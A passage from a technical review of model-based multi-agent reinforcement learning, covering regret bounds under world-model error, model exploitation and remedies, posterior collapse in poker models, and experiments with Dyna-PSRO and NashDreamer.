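3. The player's equilibrium strategy is optimal in the approximate problem. In the real problem, it therefore loses at most twice the worst error in estimated return.
4. Repeat the argument for every player.

A short calculation gives the error in return, e. The current reward contributes at most (1 − γ)·ε. The model sends up to δ of the probability to the wrong next state, which changes the value by at most the span of the rewards, and any error in later values carries over. Together, these give

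e ≤ (1 − γ)·ε + γ·[δ·span(r̂ᵢ) + e],

and solving for e gives the expression in the brackets of the theorem.

The theorem covers general-sum games with any number of players, but it assumes that every player sees the full state and all past actions. It therefore doesn't apply to poker, Battleship or Harvest. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, although *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) proves a related result for continuous ones.

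### What the bound allows in practice

Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, and that both errors are 0.01.

| Discount | Effective horizon | Error in return | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.00 | 2.00 |

Returns on this scale also lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1. With a discount of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that no player can gain more than 0.20, a fifth of the possible range. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is vacuous because it would hold for any strategy profile. Lowering the bound to 0.20 at that discount, with the same reward error, would require a transition error of about 0.0009.

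The regret bounds are high partly because they add up errors that cannot all occur. Lobel and Parr's tighter limit on the error in return lowers them to 0.18 and 1.005, but the second is still just above the largest possible regret.

They also show that the error in return can be this large. In their example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step. The model predicts a reward of 0.99 and, at each step, a 1% chance of moving permanently to a state with zero reward. With a discount of 0.99, the real return is 1 and the predicted return is about 0.50.

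In other games, model error does much less harm. Subramanian and colleagues analyze a two-player game with three states and a discount of 0.9, in which the reward error is 0.01 and the transition error is 0.05. The general formula gives an upper bound of 0.83 on player 1's regret. A finer version of the theorem replaces the span of the rewards with the span of the values, which is the difference in expected return between the best and worst states. This lowers the bound to 0.034, while the true regret is 0.0053.

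The finer bound is much lower because all three states have nearly the same value, so confusing them does little harm. In the poker example, confusing a jack with a king would change the result of the hand. The finer bound would help less there, even if the theorem applied to games with hidden cards.

### Deviations that nobody plays

Both errors in the theorem are maxima over every joint action, including those that never occur at the equilibrium. A profile is an equilibrium only if no player would do better by deviating, so the model also has to predict the outcomes of deviations correctly.

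Suppose two players in a one-step version of Harvest can each pick apples or tag the other player. If both pick, each earns 3. A player who tags a picking rival earns 5 in the real game, but the recorded games contain no tags and the model predicts 2. Both players picking is then an equilibrium in the model. The rewards they receive match the model's predictions exactly, yet each player has a regret of 2.

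More games between the same two policies would not reveal the mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for single agents by constructing environments that produce identical records, however many episodes the agent plays. The lost return comes entirely from the agent's planning method in one environment and entirely from the world model in another. Telling them apart requires trying the action missing from the records.

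The model can be less accurate about clearly bad actions. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) studies games with simulated payoffs. One of its conditions allows the error in a player's payoff for a combination of actions to be as large as half the player's estimated regret there. If an action appears to earn 10 less than the best alternative, an error of 5 in its payoff cannot make it the best choice, as long as the alternative's estimate is accurate. But an action that is bad against one coplayer may be excellent against the next, so ignoring it permanently is risky in PSRO.

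### Low regret does not guarantee equilibrium returns

Subramanian and colleagues show that the players' returns are also close to those at a true equilibrium, but only for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, every equilibrium gives player 1 the same return, V*, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least V* against any opponent. If neither player can gain more than α by switching strategies, player 1 must earn at least V* − α, because otherwise it could gain more than α by switching to an equilibrium strategy. The same argument for player 2 shows that player 1 earns at most V* + α.

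In general-sum games, an equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee. The following table gives each player's reward in a game where two players can each join a project or stay out.

| | Coplayer joins | Coplayer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Player joins | 10 | 1.01 |
| Player stays out | 9 | 1 |

Joining is always better, so the only equilibrium is for both players to join and earn 10. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 1 instead of 1.01 for joining alone. In the model, if both players stay out, neither gains by switching, so a solver could return this profile as an equilibrium. Each player's regret in the true game is only 0.01, within the theorem's limit of 0.02, but they earn 1 each instead of 10.

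## Failures seen in policies trained on faulty models, and their remedies

Error bounds describe the most harm a faulty model could do, while experiments show specific failures: policies pursue rewards that the real game never gives, long rollouts drift into impossible situations, and models fail to learn the effects of shuffling a deck. Researchers have tried remedies for all of these, but have tested some much less thoroughly than others.

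### Rewards that exist only in the model

Smith and Wellman's warm-started Harvest policy earned quite different returns in the world model and in the real game. They attribute the gap to prediction errors that accumulated during rollouts, leading to trajectories that could not occur in the real game.

A gap between a policy's returns in the model and in the real game doesn't necessarily mean the policy has learned something wrong. The Harvest models missed many of the real rewards, which could make returns in the model too low. A more serious possibility is model exploitation, in which the policy learns to reach situations whose value the model overestimates. Its return in the model then rises without a matching improvement in the real game.

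This can happen even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose ten policies would each earn 5 apples in the real game, and the model's estimate for each one is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so training will almost always choose a policy that earns 6 apples in the model and 5 in reality.

Smith and Wellman's remedy is to finish training in the real game, where false rewards do not appear. This worked well in Harvest, but it requires real experience that the model was supposed to save, and it cannot be used when real play is too dangerous or expensive.

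### Retraining the model as the policy changes

Exploitation is easier to see when a policy trains only in the model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, with all the reinforcement learning done in a world model that generates video. In one example, the model shows the gripper picking up an object that the real gripper misses. During training, the success rate in the model could keep rising while the success rate in the real environment (here, a standard set of simulated robot tasks) lagged behind.

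Part of the problem was that the policy's actions had moved away from the model's training data. WoVR therefore pauses after the first stage of training, records new trajectories with the improved policy, and retrains the model on them. It also starts some rollouts near the point where the policy tends to fail, so fewer prediction errors accumulate before the rollout gets there. The table shows what each change contributed, averaged over two groups of tasks. The original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time.

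| Trajectories used to train the model | Some rollouts start near likely failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

Adding 1,000 more trajectories from the original policy raised the success rate by 1.7 points, while adding the same number from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the comparison supports the idea that a model needs data from the policy it is training. Dyna-PSRO meets this need by training its model on new games throughout the run.

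Changing the starting states added 2.8 points. This change would be harder to use in a card game, where stored states reflect how an earlier opponent played its hands, as in the poker example above.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

In some applications, the trainer cannot collect new data. Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, trained automated cars to reduce congestion where a slip road joins a motorway. The automated cars made up 15% of the traffic, and simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The training data were 1,000 recorded simulation runs, or about 1 million transitions, and the policies then learned entirely inside the world model.

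Gaps in the data are harder to notice when there are several cars, because each car's action may be common in the recordings even if the combination never occurs. For example, the data might contain many cases of either of two cars braking, but none of both braking at once. A policy could then exploit errors in the model's predictions for that combination.

To detect such cases, Liu and colleagues use an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. They train seven networks, each on a different random part of every batch of data. Where the data is plentiful, the networks should make similar predictions. Where it is sparse, their guesses tend to differ. The measure of disagreement is

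χ = √[ (1/K) · Σₖ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖² ],

where K is the number of networks, μₖ is network k's average prediction for the next state, and μ̄ is the mean of these predictions. The method uses χ in two ways:

- It subtracts 0.5·χ from the predicted reward at every planned step.
- It stops the rollout and discards the current step if χ reaches a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the values measured on held-out data.

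Suppose that four networks predict a value of 20 and three predict 27. Their mean is 23 and χ is √12, or about 3.5. A predicted reward of 10 then becomes about 8.3. An action with a predicted reward of 9 and a χ of 0.5 would have its reward reduced only to 8.75, so the learner would prefer it.

Rollouts last at most five steps. On data like the held-out set, about one step in 20 reaches the threshold. If steps were independent, about 23% of rollouts would stop early. The share would rise if the policy moved into unfamiliar traffic.

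The experiments compared policies trained with and without a world model, using four ways of representing the traffic. The table gives the average travel time in seconds. It was 145.81 without any control and 107.93 with a policy that learned by trial and error in the simulator.

| Representation of the traffic | Without a world model | With a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Density and speed, with training guided by traffic equations | 120.69 | 116.96 |
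| Density and speed, learned from data alone | 127.40 | 122.92 |
| Learned latent state | 129.23 | 127.59 |
| All the cars' observations joined together | 135.90 | 132.14 |

The world model shortened travel times by 1.6 to 4.5 seconds in all four comparisons. Adding the traffic equations to the density-and-speed model made a larger difference, about 6 seconds. It also reduced that model's error in predicting the true traffic state from 0.41 to 0.10.

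Of the four models, the one that used the joined observations had the lowest state-prediction error, but its policy had the longest travel times of any policy that used a model. Each model's error is measured in its own representation, so a low error may only mean that the representation is easy to predict.

None of the comparisons removes the reward penalty or the early stopping, so the experiment doesn't measure how much either one helps. The ensemble can also miss errors, because its seven networks are trained on the same recordings and can all make the same wrong prediction. χ is then low, and the policy can exploit the error.

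### Adapting rollout length to measured error

An older method measures the model's errors directly. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied single agents that use a model to estimate the value of a state. The agent adds the rewards predicted over the next h steps to its existing estimate of the value of the final predicted state, then trains its value function towards the total.

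If a model wrongly predicts that a door leads to a reward, the value of the state in front of the door becomes too high. Later updates carry the error back to the states that lead there, even if the model predicts those states perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues avoid this by learning how much error to expect from each starting state. For every recorded transition, they measure W, the distance between the real next state and the model's prediction. They then treat W as if it were a reward and learn its discounted sum with ordinary reinforcement learning:

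E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γ · E(s′, a′, h − 1), on average.

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action chosen there, and E is zero when h is zero. The agent computes a value estimate for every rollout length h up to a maximum and takes their weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(−E/τ), where E is the expected error for that length. The constant τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the error grows. If τ = 1 and the expected errors are 0, 0.5 and 2 for rollouts of zero, one and two steps, the weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so the agent mostly relies on its existing value estimate.

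In a maze with four rooms, Xiao and colleagues gave an agent a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. With a fixed rollout length, learning diverged. A version that adapted the rollout length, using longer rollouts where the model was accurate, learned better than both the fixed version and an agent without a model.

This approach can detect errors that every network in an ensemble would share, because it compares predictions with real outcomes. However, it cannot be used where there are no real transitions to compare against, which is where ensemble disagreement would be most useful. Xiao and colleagues also measure error by the distance between states, which can be misleading in a card game.

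### Payoff tables from long rollouts

Smith and Wellman tried to fill in PSRO's payoff table from Harvest rollouts, and their results show how far predictions drift over whole episodes. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries) between a table from real games and the tables generated by each of the seven models from their data-diversity experiment.

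The distances were generally above 100, and several were above 1,000. If the tables covered the same 16 policy pairings as the accuracy tests, with a payoff for each player, a distance of 100 would mean a typical error of about 18 apples per payoff, compared with the baseline policy's return of 23. A distance of 1,000 would mean a typical error of about 177 apples, more than a player could collect by picking one at every step of a 100-step episode.

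Errors of this size make the empirical game useless. The solver would give weight to policies with inflated payoffs, and PSRO would then train its next responses against the wrong coplayer strategies. Smith and Wellman found that the solutions computed from these tables were also inaccurate, so Dyna-PSRO still fills in its payoff table from real play. (In a game with only one move, such as rock-paper-scissors, no separate world model is necessary because the payoff table already is one.)

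### Training a model on its own predictions

To limit this drift, Smith and Wellman trained their models with scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces real inputs with the model's own predictions. At each step of a recorded sequence, the model receives the true observation with probability ε and its own previous prediction otherwise.

Their version is *action-conditioned*, which means that the model always receives the players' true actions. The recorded next observation is the result of those actions, so it would be the wrong target if the actions changed. The value of ε depends on the number of training updates, t:

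| Training updates | Probability of a true observation, ε |
|---|---|
| Up to 250,000 | 1 |
| 250,000 to 1,000,000 | 4/3 − t/750,000 |
| 1,000,000 to 1,250,000 | 0 |

Halfway through the decline, at 625,000 updates, ε is 0.5. Five consecutive inputs then have a 1 in 32 chance of all being predictions, so the model trains on many short runs of its own output and a few longer ones. Earlier single-agent methods lengthened these runs on a fixed schedule. Smith and Wellman expected a fixed schedule to work badly in games because the data can change sharply when the coplayers' strategies change. Random sampling instead keeps a mixture of short and long runs for most of training.

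The models that produced the inaccurate payoff tables were trained with scheduled sampling, so it was not enough to prevent drift. This may be partly because the training sequences contained only 20 transitions, a fifth of a full Harvest episode. Smith and Wellman didn't train any models without scheduled sampling for comparison, so its benefit in Harvest is unknown.

WoVR uses a related technique, adding slight noise to the recent video frames that the model receives during training but always including the episode's first frame, without noise, as a fixed reference. Jiang and colleagues measured the visual difference between predicted and real frames. Over 128 frames, it was 0.051 for the full model, 0.054 without the noise and 0.064 without the reference frame. Over 512 frames, it was 0.091, 0.099 and 0.133. The reference frame therefore helped more than the noise, especially in long rollouts.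 It would probably help less in Harvest, where each player's window moves around the orchard and soon has little in common with the first observation.

### Predicting several steps at once

A multi-step model avoids using predictions as inputs altogether. Asadi and colleagues train a separate function for each number of steps ahead, up to a maximum of H. Every function starts from the same real state. A three-step rollout from state s₁ works as follows:

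1. The policy chooses action a₁ in s₁. The one-step function predicts s₂ from s₁ and a₁.
2. The policy chooses a₂ after receiving the predicted s₂. The two-step function predicts s₃ from s₁, a₁ and a₂.
3. The policy chooses a₃ after receiving the predicted s₃. The three-step function predicts s₄ from s₁ and all three actions.

A multi-step model has a separate function for each number of steps ahead, and its predicted states only help to choose actions and are never fed back into the model. This changes the bound on the error in the return. In a rollout of H steps, a one-step model's error at step h counts H − h times, while the error of each function in a multi-step model counts once. If all the errors are the same size, the total for an eight-step rollout is 28 errors with the one-step model and 7 with the multi-step model. In practice, predicting seven steps ahead is harder than predicting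 one, so the improvement depends on how quickly the functions' errors grow with distance.

Asadi and colleagues tested the method on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They trained the value function on rollouts of up to eight steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. The multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model on all three tasks, and its predictions were more accurate many steps ahead. The multi-step model requires training H functions, but its total running time was always less than twice that of the one-step model.

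These functions would be much harder to learn in games. Two Harvest players have 64 joint actions, so there are 262,144 possible sequences of three joint actions and about 280 trillion of eight. Errors can also still spread in one way. A wrong predicted observation can lead any player to choose a different action, and all later predictions then depend on that action.

### Why a model may ignore the cards

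Short rollouts do not help if the model gets the first event of the game wrong. Holeček and Lisý found this problem in Leduc poker, where NashDreamer with its default settings did worse than the same learning algorithm without a world model. The model failed to identify the players' private cards, and its reconstruction of a hand often gave substantial weight to several cards at once.

The cause is the part of the training loss that penalises differences between the encoder's and the dynamics predictor's distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Only the encoder receives the cards. If the encoder identifies the actual deal with certainty and the predictor correctly gives each of the 30 deals a probability of 1/30, the divergence is

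log(1 ÷ 1/30) = log 30 ≈ 3.40.

The loss includes the divergence twice, once with a weight of 1 to train the predictor to match the encoder, and once with a weight of 0.1 to make the encoder's output easier to predict. Even a perfect model therefore has a minimum loss of 1.1 times the entropy of the chance event, a measure of its unpredictability. At each deal, this is 1.1 × 3.40 = 3.74.

If the encoder's output stops depending on the cards, the two distributions become identical and the divergence term of the loss falls to zero. This is called posterior collapse. It makes the model's reconstructions worse, but training favours the collapsed model if the reconstruction loss rises by less than the divergence falls.

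Holeček and Lisý prove that this can happen with an artificial game that starts with a chance event with 101 equally likely outcomes. The outcome determines one number in a player's observation and one part of the final reward. On the scale used by the loss, both range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They compare two models:

- The perfect model distinguishes all 101 outcomes. Its loss is 1.1 × log 101, or about 5.08.
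- The collapsed model ignores the outcome and predicts 0.5 for both numbers. Its observation loss is at most 0.25 and its reward loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for a total of at most 0.94.

The collapsed model has a much lower loss, even though it has learned nothing about the chance event. More training would not correct this, because the training objective favours the wrong model. The theorem proves only that such environments exist, but the same argument applies to single-agent DreamerV3.

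DreamerV3 still works well in many games with randomness. Holeček and Lisý explain that collapse is most harmful when a chance event has many distinct outcomes that matter for strategy. The randomness added to Atari games usually has few outcomes or resembles noise, and most Minecraft frames are predictable from earlier ones. In poker, by contrast, a hidden card is a small part of the observation but can decide the hand.

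Results on five-card Goofspiel support this explanation. The game has no chance events, so the entropy is zero and collapsing gives a model no advantage. The same architecture learned the game's rules almost perfectly with the default settings.

### Four versions of the Leduc model

Holeček and Lisý tried three changes to the default model. The *tuned* version reduces both KL weights by a factor of ten, to 0.1 and 0.01. The *one-way* version uses a weight of 0.1 for the predictor and removes the encoder's term, so training does not push the encoder to ignore the cards. The *flat* version uses the tuned weights but changes the random variable z from two separate choices among six categories to a single choice among 34.

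The table shows the KL divergence for Leduc's two kinds of chance event, the opening deal and the public card revealed before the second betting round. A value below the ideal means the model fails to distinguish some outcomes, while a value well above it means the predictor spreads its probability too widely. The last column gives the average observation error over whole rollouts.

| Version | Divergence at the deal (ideal 3.40) | Divergence at the public card (ideal 1.39) | Observation error |
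|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| Tuned | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0.54 |
| One-way | 3.45 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| Flat | 1.5 | 1.39 | 0.83 |

All four versions learned the legal actions and the end of the game within about 1,000 steps, so their problems were only with the cards and the rewards that depend on them. At the deal, a divergence of 1.5 corresponds to distinguishing about e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.5 outcomes out of 30.

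The tuned version recovered most of the lost information, and its policy did about as well as a model-free learner that reuses old games. The tuned model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players because its predictor treats the two parts of z as independent. If each part represents one player's card, two independent draws from six cards will match one time in six, but a real deck cannot deal the same card twice.

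The flat version could represent all 30 deals with a single choice, but it distinguished no more of them at the deal than the default did. Its policy still did almost as well as the tuned version's. The model had learned to determine player 1's card on the first turn and player 2's on the second. This order is wrong, but it makes no strategic difference as long as player 2 receives the card before acting and the card's probabilities do not depend on what player 1 did.

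The one-way version had the worst policy of the four late in training, even though Holeček and Lisý's theory favours it. Removing the encoder's term should lead either to a perfect model or to one with several codes for the same situation, which is harmless. But the encoder kept changing its codes faster than the predictor could learn them. At the public card, the divergence of 2.4 is about what a predictor would have if it spread its probability evenly over 11 outcomes, but only four exist. Averaged over all chance events, the predictor gave 63% of its probability to situations that the game cannot produce, compared with 43% for the default and 7% for the tuned version.

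Despite this, the one-way version had the lowest observation error. Holeček and Lisý attribute this to their error measure, which records the largest error in each observation, so uncertainty spread thinly over several cards scores low. The test also matches each predicted chance event to the most similar real outcome, so it doesn't check whether outcomes occur with the right probabilities, which a poker policy needs to decide when to call or fold.

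How strongly to penalize the encoder remains an open question. A strong penalty can cause collapse, but without one the codes may drift. Careful tuning worked fairly well in Leduc, but the right weights depend on which chance events the players reach and how often. This changes as their policies improve, so Holeček and Lisý argue that no fixed setting is sound in general.

### Errors passed from one response to the next

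Smith and Wellman warn that because all the responses in Dyna-PSRO share one world model, the model's errors can pass from one response to the next and reinforce each other.

Some model errors should correct themselves. If the Harvest model overestimates the benefit of tagging, the next response will tag too often. Its real training games will include the low rewards from this tagging, and those games will become new data for the model. The payoff table also comes from real games, so the solver will give that response little weight if it plays badly.

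An underestimate can last much longer. If the model wrongly predicts that tagging is useless, the policy learns to avoid it during the warm start and may rarely try it in real play. The new data then contains few tags, so the model stays wrong and the next response starts with the same bias. The payoff table cannot reveal the mistake either, because it contains no policy that tags well. Sutton's maze agents had a similar problem when they failed to find a new shortcut.

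Smith and Wellman rely on the variety of strategies in PSRO to reduce such biases, but they call this only a first step and did not measure how long errors persist between rounds. The uncertainty penalty used for traffic control could make underestimates worse. If the data contains few tags, the models in an ensemble will probably make different predictions about their effects, and the penalty will discourage the policy from trying them. That caution makes sense for cars that must learn from fixed recordings. In PSRO, where new real games are available, it may be better to reward the learner for trying actions on which the predictions differ. Smith and Wellman mention single-agent work that uses model uncertainty to guide exploration this way, but Dyna-PSRO doesn't do so.

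## Real experience saved when solving games

The Harvest tests above trained one response at a time and did not count the real games used to train the world model. Measuring the saving over a whole run requires counting every real game, whether it trains a response, estimates a payoff or supplies data for the model. Smith and Wellman did this for Dyna-PSRO in three general-sum games, and Holeček and Lisý did it for NashDreamer in five zero-sum games.

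### One round of Dyna-PSRO

Smith and Wellman make two changes to PSRO. A world model trains alongside the usual steps, and each new policy learns from planned experience as well as real experience. From the second round on, after model warm-up, each round works as follows:

1. The solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table.
2. Each player's new policy gets a policy warm start.
3. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and planned experience, and searches one step ahead in its real training games, as in the Harvest tests.
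4. From time to time, separate real games evaluate the policy when it always takes its most probable action.
5. Once every player's policy is finished, more real games fill in the missing entries of the payoff table.

All the real games from steps 3, 4 and 5 go into the world model's data store. Ordinary PSRO plays these games too, so the model's data requires no extra real experience. Training the model and generating planned games take additional computation.

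All the players' responses train in parallel, each with its own processes for real, planned and evaluation games. The world model trains at the same time, so a policy's early real games can improve the model while that policy is still learning. The payoff games start only after all the new policies are trained, and the next round starts only after the new solution is computed.

### Regret and real experience in three games

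The first test game was the version of Harvest described earlier, which Smith and Wellman call Harvest: Categorical because each cell's content is a category. The other two games use images and last up to 1,000 steps. Harvest: RGB is a second version of the apple-picking game. In Running With Scissors, players collect rock, paper and scissors items, and one player can then tag the other to start a contest, which is decided by the items each has collected.

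The table shows the regret of each method's solution, summed over the players, with 95% confidence intervals from five seeds. As before, one experience is 20 transitions.

| Game | Dyna-PSRO | PSRO at a similar point | PSRO over its full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Categorical | 0 after 3.2 million experiences | – | 5.45 ± 1.62 at best, within 20 million |
| Harvest: RGB | 0.89 ± 0.74 after 5.12 million | 6.42 ± 4.73 after 5.12 million | 2.50 ± 2.24 at the end |
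| Running With Scissors | 0.0020 ± 0.0005 after 10.6 million | 0.0067 ± 0.0025 after 9.6 million | 0.0035 ± 0.0007 at the end |

The saving was clearest in Harvest: Categorical, where PSRO never matched Dyna-PSRO's result, even with more than six times as much real experience. Dyna-PSRO needed only about two and a half times the 1.28 million experiences used to train a single response in the earlier tests. Smith and Wellman attribute this to search during training, which helped Dyna-PSRO find an effective policy within a few rounds. The improvement was more gradual in the other two games, and Smith and Wellman think it came from reusing knowledge of the game's rules.

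The evidence from Harvest: RGB is weaker. After 5.12 million experiences, the intervals for Dyna-PSRO and PSRO were only just separate. PSRO's final interval overlapped Dyna-PSRO's interval at 5.12 million, so PSRO may have matched that earlier result by the end. In Running With Scissors, Dyna-PSRO's regret after 10.6 million experiences was clearly below PSRO's final regret, but only by 0.0015. Regret is measured in each game's own rewards, so its size can't be compared across games.

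These runs also don't show which kind of planning produced the saving, because Dyna-PSRO used all of them together. As in the earlier Harvest tests, no baseline reused old games to match Dyna-PSRO's extra updates, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of the planning and the extra updates.

### What the measured regret can hide

Smith and Wellman measured regret only against the policies the two methods had found. For each seed, they put these policies into one payoff table, the *combined game*, and played more games to fill in the missing entries.

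This can make one method look better than it is. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, method A has found only "always rock" and method B has found "always rock" and "always paper". A's solution is for both players to play rock, and B's is for both to play paper.

| | Regret in the combined game | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| Method A: both play rock | 2 | 2 |
| Method B: both play paper | 0 | 2 |

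Both solutions are equally easy to exploit, because a player can gain 1 by switching to paper in the first and to scissors in the second. The combined game does not include the second deviation because neither method has found scissors.

The same problem could affect Dyna-PSRO's result of zero regret. Its solution is an equilibrium among the policies in its own table at that point, so only PSRO's policies and Dyna-PSRO's later ones could be profitable deviations. If PSRO's policies are weak, this is an easy test, while PSRO's solution has to withstand Dyna-PSRO's stronger responses. Finding strong responses is an advantage, but it does not show that a solution is close to equilibrium. Smith and Wellman acknowledge that inaccuracies in combined-game regret may make the comparison between the methods misleading. A stricter test would train new policies to exploit each final solution, as Holeček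 and Lisý did for their larger games.

### NashDreamer in games with exact NashConv

Holeček and Lisý present NashDreamer as an addition to an existing learning algorithm, so they compared each algorithm with and without the world model, using the same amount of real play. They trained each version of RNaD and MMD, the two algorithms from the warm-up tests, with 10 random seeds. Each full run used 1.92 million real games, including those played during model warm-up.

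Three of the games were small enough to calculate NashConv exactly. Holeček and Lisý extracted each trained policy's action probabilities in every situation and computed the best response over the full tree of the real game. Unlike combined-game regret, this measure covers every possible deviation.

The clearest gain was in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. RNaD with the world model reached ordinary RNaD's final NashConv after about a quarter of the real interactions, and then continued to improve. If games were of similar length throughout, it reached that level in about 480,000 games instead of 1.92 million. Model warm-up took 128,000 of those 480,000 games.

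MMD learned faster in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe with the model than without it, but eventually reached about the same NashConv either way. MMD converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players keep some randomness in their choices, so its NashConv would stay above zero even with a perfect model.

In five-card Goofspiel, RNaD reached a similar final result with or without the model, but needed substantially less real play with it. MMD gained little from the model in that game because it converged early. In Leduc poker, the default model's errors about the cards made the results worse.

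All the methods received a summary of everything a player had observed so far, which made the comparison fair but reduced how much information the model had to store. NashDreamer did almost as well in five-card Goofspiel when it received only the latest observation. Holeček and Lisý did not repeat this check in the larger games.

### Goofspiel 13 and Battleship

The other two games, Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5-by-5 board, were too large for exact NashConv. In Goofspiel, players bid for prizes revealed in random order. For these games, Holeček and Lisý searched for best responses with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each trained policy and each player, they froze the policy, trained 10 opponents against it for 3,000 gradient steps, and evaluated each opponent over 100,000 games. They then added the highest returns found for the two players.

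The result is a lower bound on NashConv, because a longer search might find a better response. Values can therefore be compared only between policies tested with the same search budget. In the table, lower is better, and each minibatch is 64 real games. The last column compares the versions with and without a world model.

| Game and algorithm | Minibatches | No model | Replay of old games | World model | Do the intervals overlap? |
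|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel 13, RNaD | 10,000 | 0.742 ± 0.388 | 0.756 ± 0.074 | 0.469 ± 0.138 | Yes |
| | 20,000 | 0.448 ± 0.247 | 0.531 ± 0.061 | 0.250 ± 0.145 | Yes |
| | 30,000 | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 0.168 ± 0.139 | Yes |
| Goofspiel 13, MMD | 10,000 | 0.827 ± 0.076 | – | 0.853 ± 0.074 | Yes |
| | 20,000 | 0.741 ± 0.093 | – | 0.791 ± 0.085 | Yes |
| | 30,000 | 0.732 ± 0.075 | – | 0.763 ± 0.075 | Yes |
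| Battleship, RNaD | 10,000 | 1.416 ± 0.066 | 1.438 ± 0.086 | 1.199 ± 0.131 | No |
| | 20,000 | 1.326 ± 0.132 | 1.395 ± 0.122 | 1.184 ± 0.168 | Yes |
| | 30,000 | 1.155 ± 0.183 | 1.223 ± 0.120 | 1.169 ± 0.256 | Yes, no gain |
| Battleship, MMD | 10,000 | 1.306 ± 0.070 | – | 1.209 ± 0.126 | Yes |
| | 20,000 | 1.161 ± 0.095 | – | 0.969 ± 0.097 | They just touch |
| | 30,000 | 1.022 ± 0.150 | – | 0.817 ± 0.161 | Yes |

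The intervals cover two standard deviations on either side of the mean across the 10 seeds. They show the variation between individual runs, which is larger than the uncertainty in the mean, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. For example, for RNaD in Goofspiel 13 at 30,000 minibatches, the means differ by 0.188, about 3.7 times the standard error of the difference. The average improvement is therefore probably real, although a single run with the model could easily do worse than one without it.

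The model saved about a third of the real play in two of the four combinations. In Goofspiel 13, RNaD with the model had a lower average NashConv after 20,000 minibatches than ordinary RNaD had after 30,000. The same was true of MMD in Battleship.

The model did not help in the other two combinations of algorithm and game by the end of training. RNaD in Battleship did better with the model early on, but lost this advantage by 30,000 minibatches. MMD in Goofspiel 13 did slightly worse with the model at all three checkpoints. A world model can therefore help one algorithm and not another in the same game.

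### Replaying old games instead

A simpler way to get more from each real game is to store it and train on it again. Holeček and Lisý tested this with a version of RNaD that kept up to 10,000 recent games. For every new game, it reused 26 stored games in Goofspiel 13 and 40 in Battleship. NashDreamer generated only 13 planned games in Goofspiel 13 and 28 in Battleship, so it did not have the advantage of more training data.

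Replay worked well in the smaller games. In five-card Goofspiel, it helped about as much as the world model, mostly early in training. It also helped in Leduc and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, though NashDreamer remained better throughout in the latter. In the two largest games, RNaD had a higher (worse) average NashConv with replay than without it at every checkpoint.

Holeček and Lisý think this happened because the policies had changed since the stored games were played. To correct for this, RNaD weights each stored game by how likely the current policy is to choose the same actions, relative to the policy that played the game. The weight is the product of the ratios for each action, so it can grow quickly. If each recorded action is now 1.5 times as likely as when the game was played, the weight is about 7.6 after five actions and about 85,000 after 28. A few games can then dominate an update.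 Holeček and Lisý capped the weights at 100, and in Battleship training diverged without the cap.

Planned games avoid most of this problem because the current policies play them. This advantage should matter more in longer games, but compounding error also matters more in those games.

### The cost in total transitions

NashDreamer used less real play than ordinary RNaD but needed much more training overall. In the three smaller games, Holeček and Lisý found that it used roughly 10 times as many transitions to train its policies to a similar NashConv, counting real, planned and replayed transitions.

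A rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that ordinary training uses N real transitions, while training with a model uses N/4 real transitions and 10N in total, so 9.75N are planned. If a real transition costs r and a planned one costs p, the model reduces the total cost when

N·r > (N/4)·r + 9.75·N·p, or r > 13·p.

A real transition would therefore have to take more than about 13 times as long to generate as a planned one, before counting the time needed to train the model. A slow network emulator might meet this condition, but a fast card-game simulator probably would not.

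The extra transitions do not fully explain NashDreamer's advantage, because the replay version of RNaD used even more of them. In five-card Goofspiel and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, NashDreamer reached a lower NashConv than the replay version at similar total counts. The source of the extra experience evidently matters as well as the amount.

### Head-to-head results can disagree with NashConv

Holeček and Lisý also had the trained policies play each other in the two largest games. They ran a million games for each pairing of seeds in each seat. The table shows how often an algorithm with a world model beat the same algorithm without one.

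| Game and algorithm | 10,000 minibatches | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, RNaD | 66.7% | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| Battleship, MMD | 61.5% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Goofspiel 13, RNaD | 50.3% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
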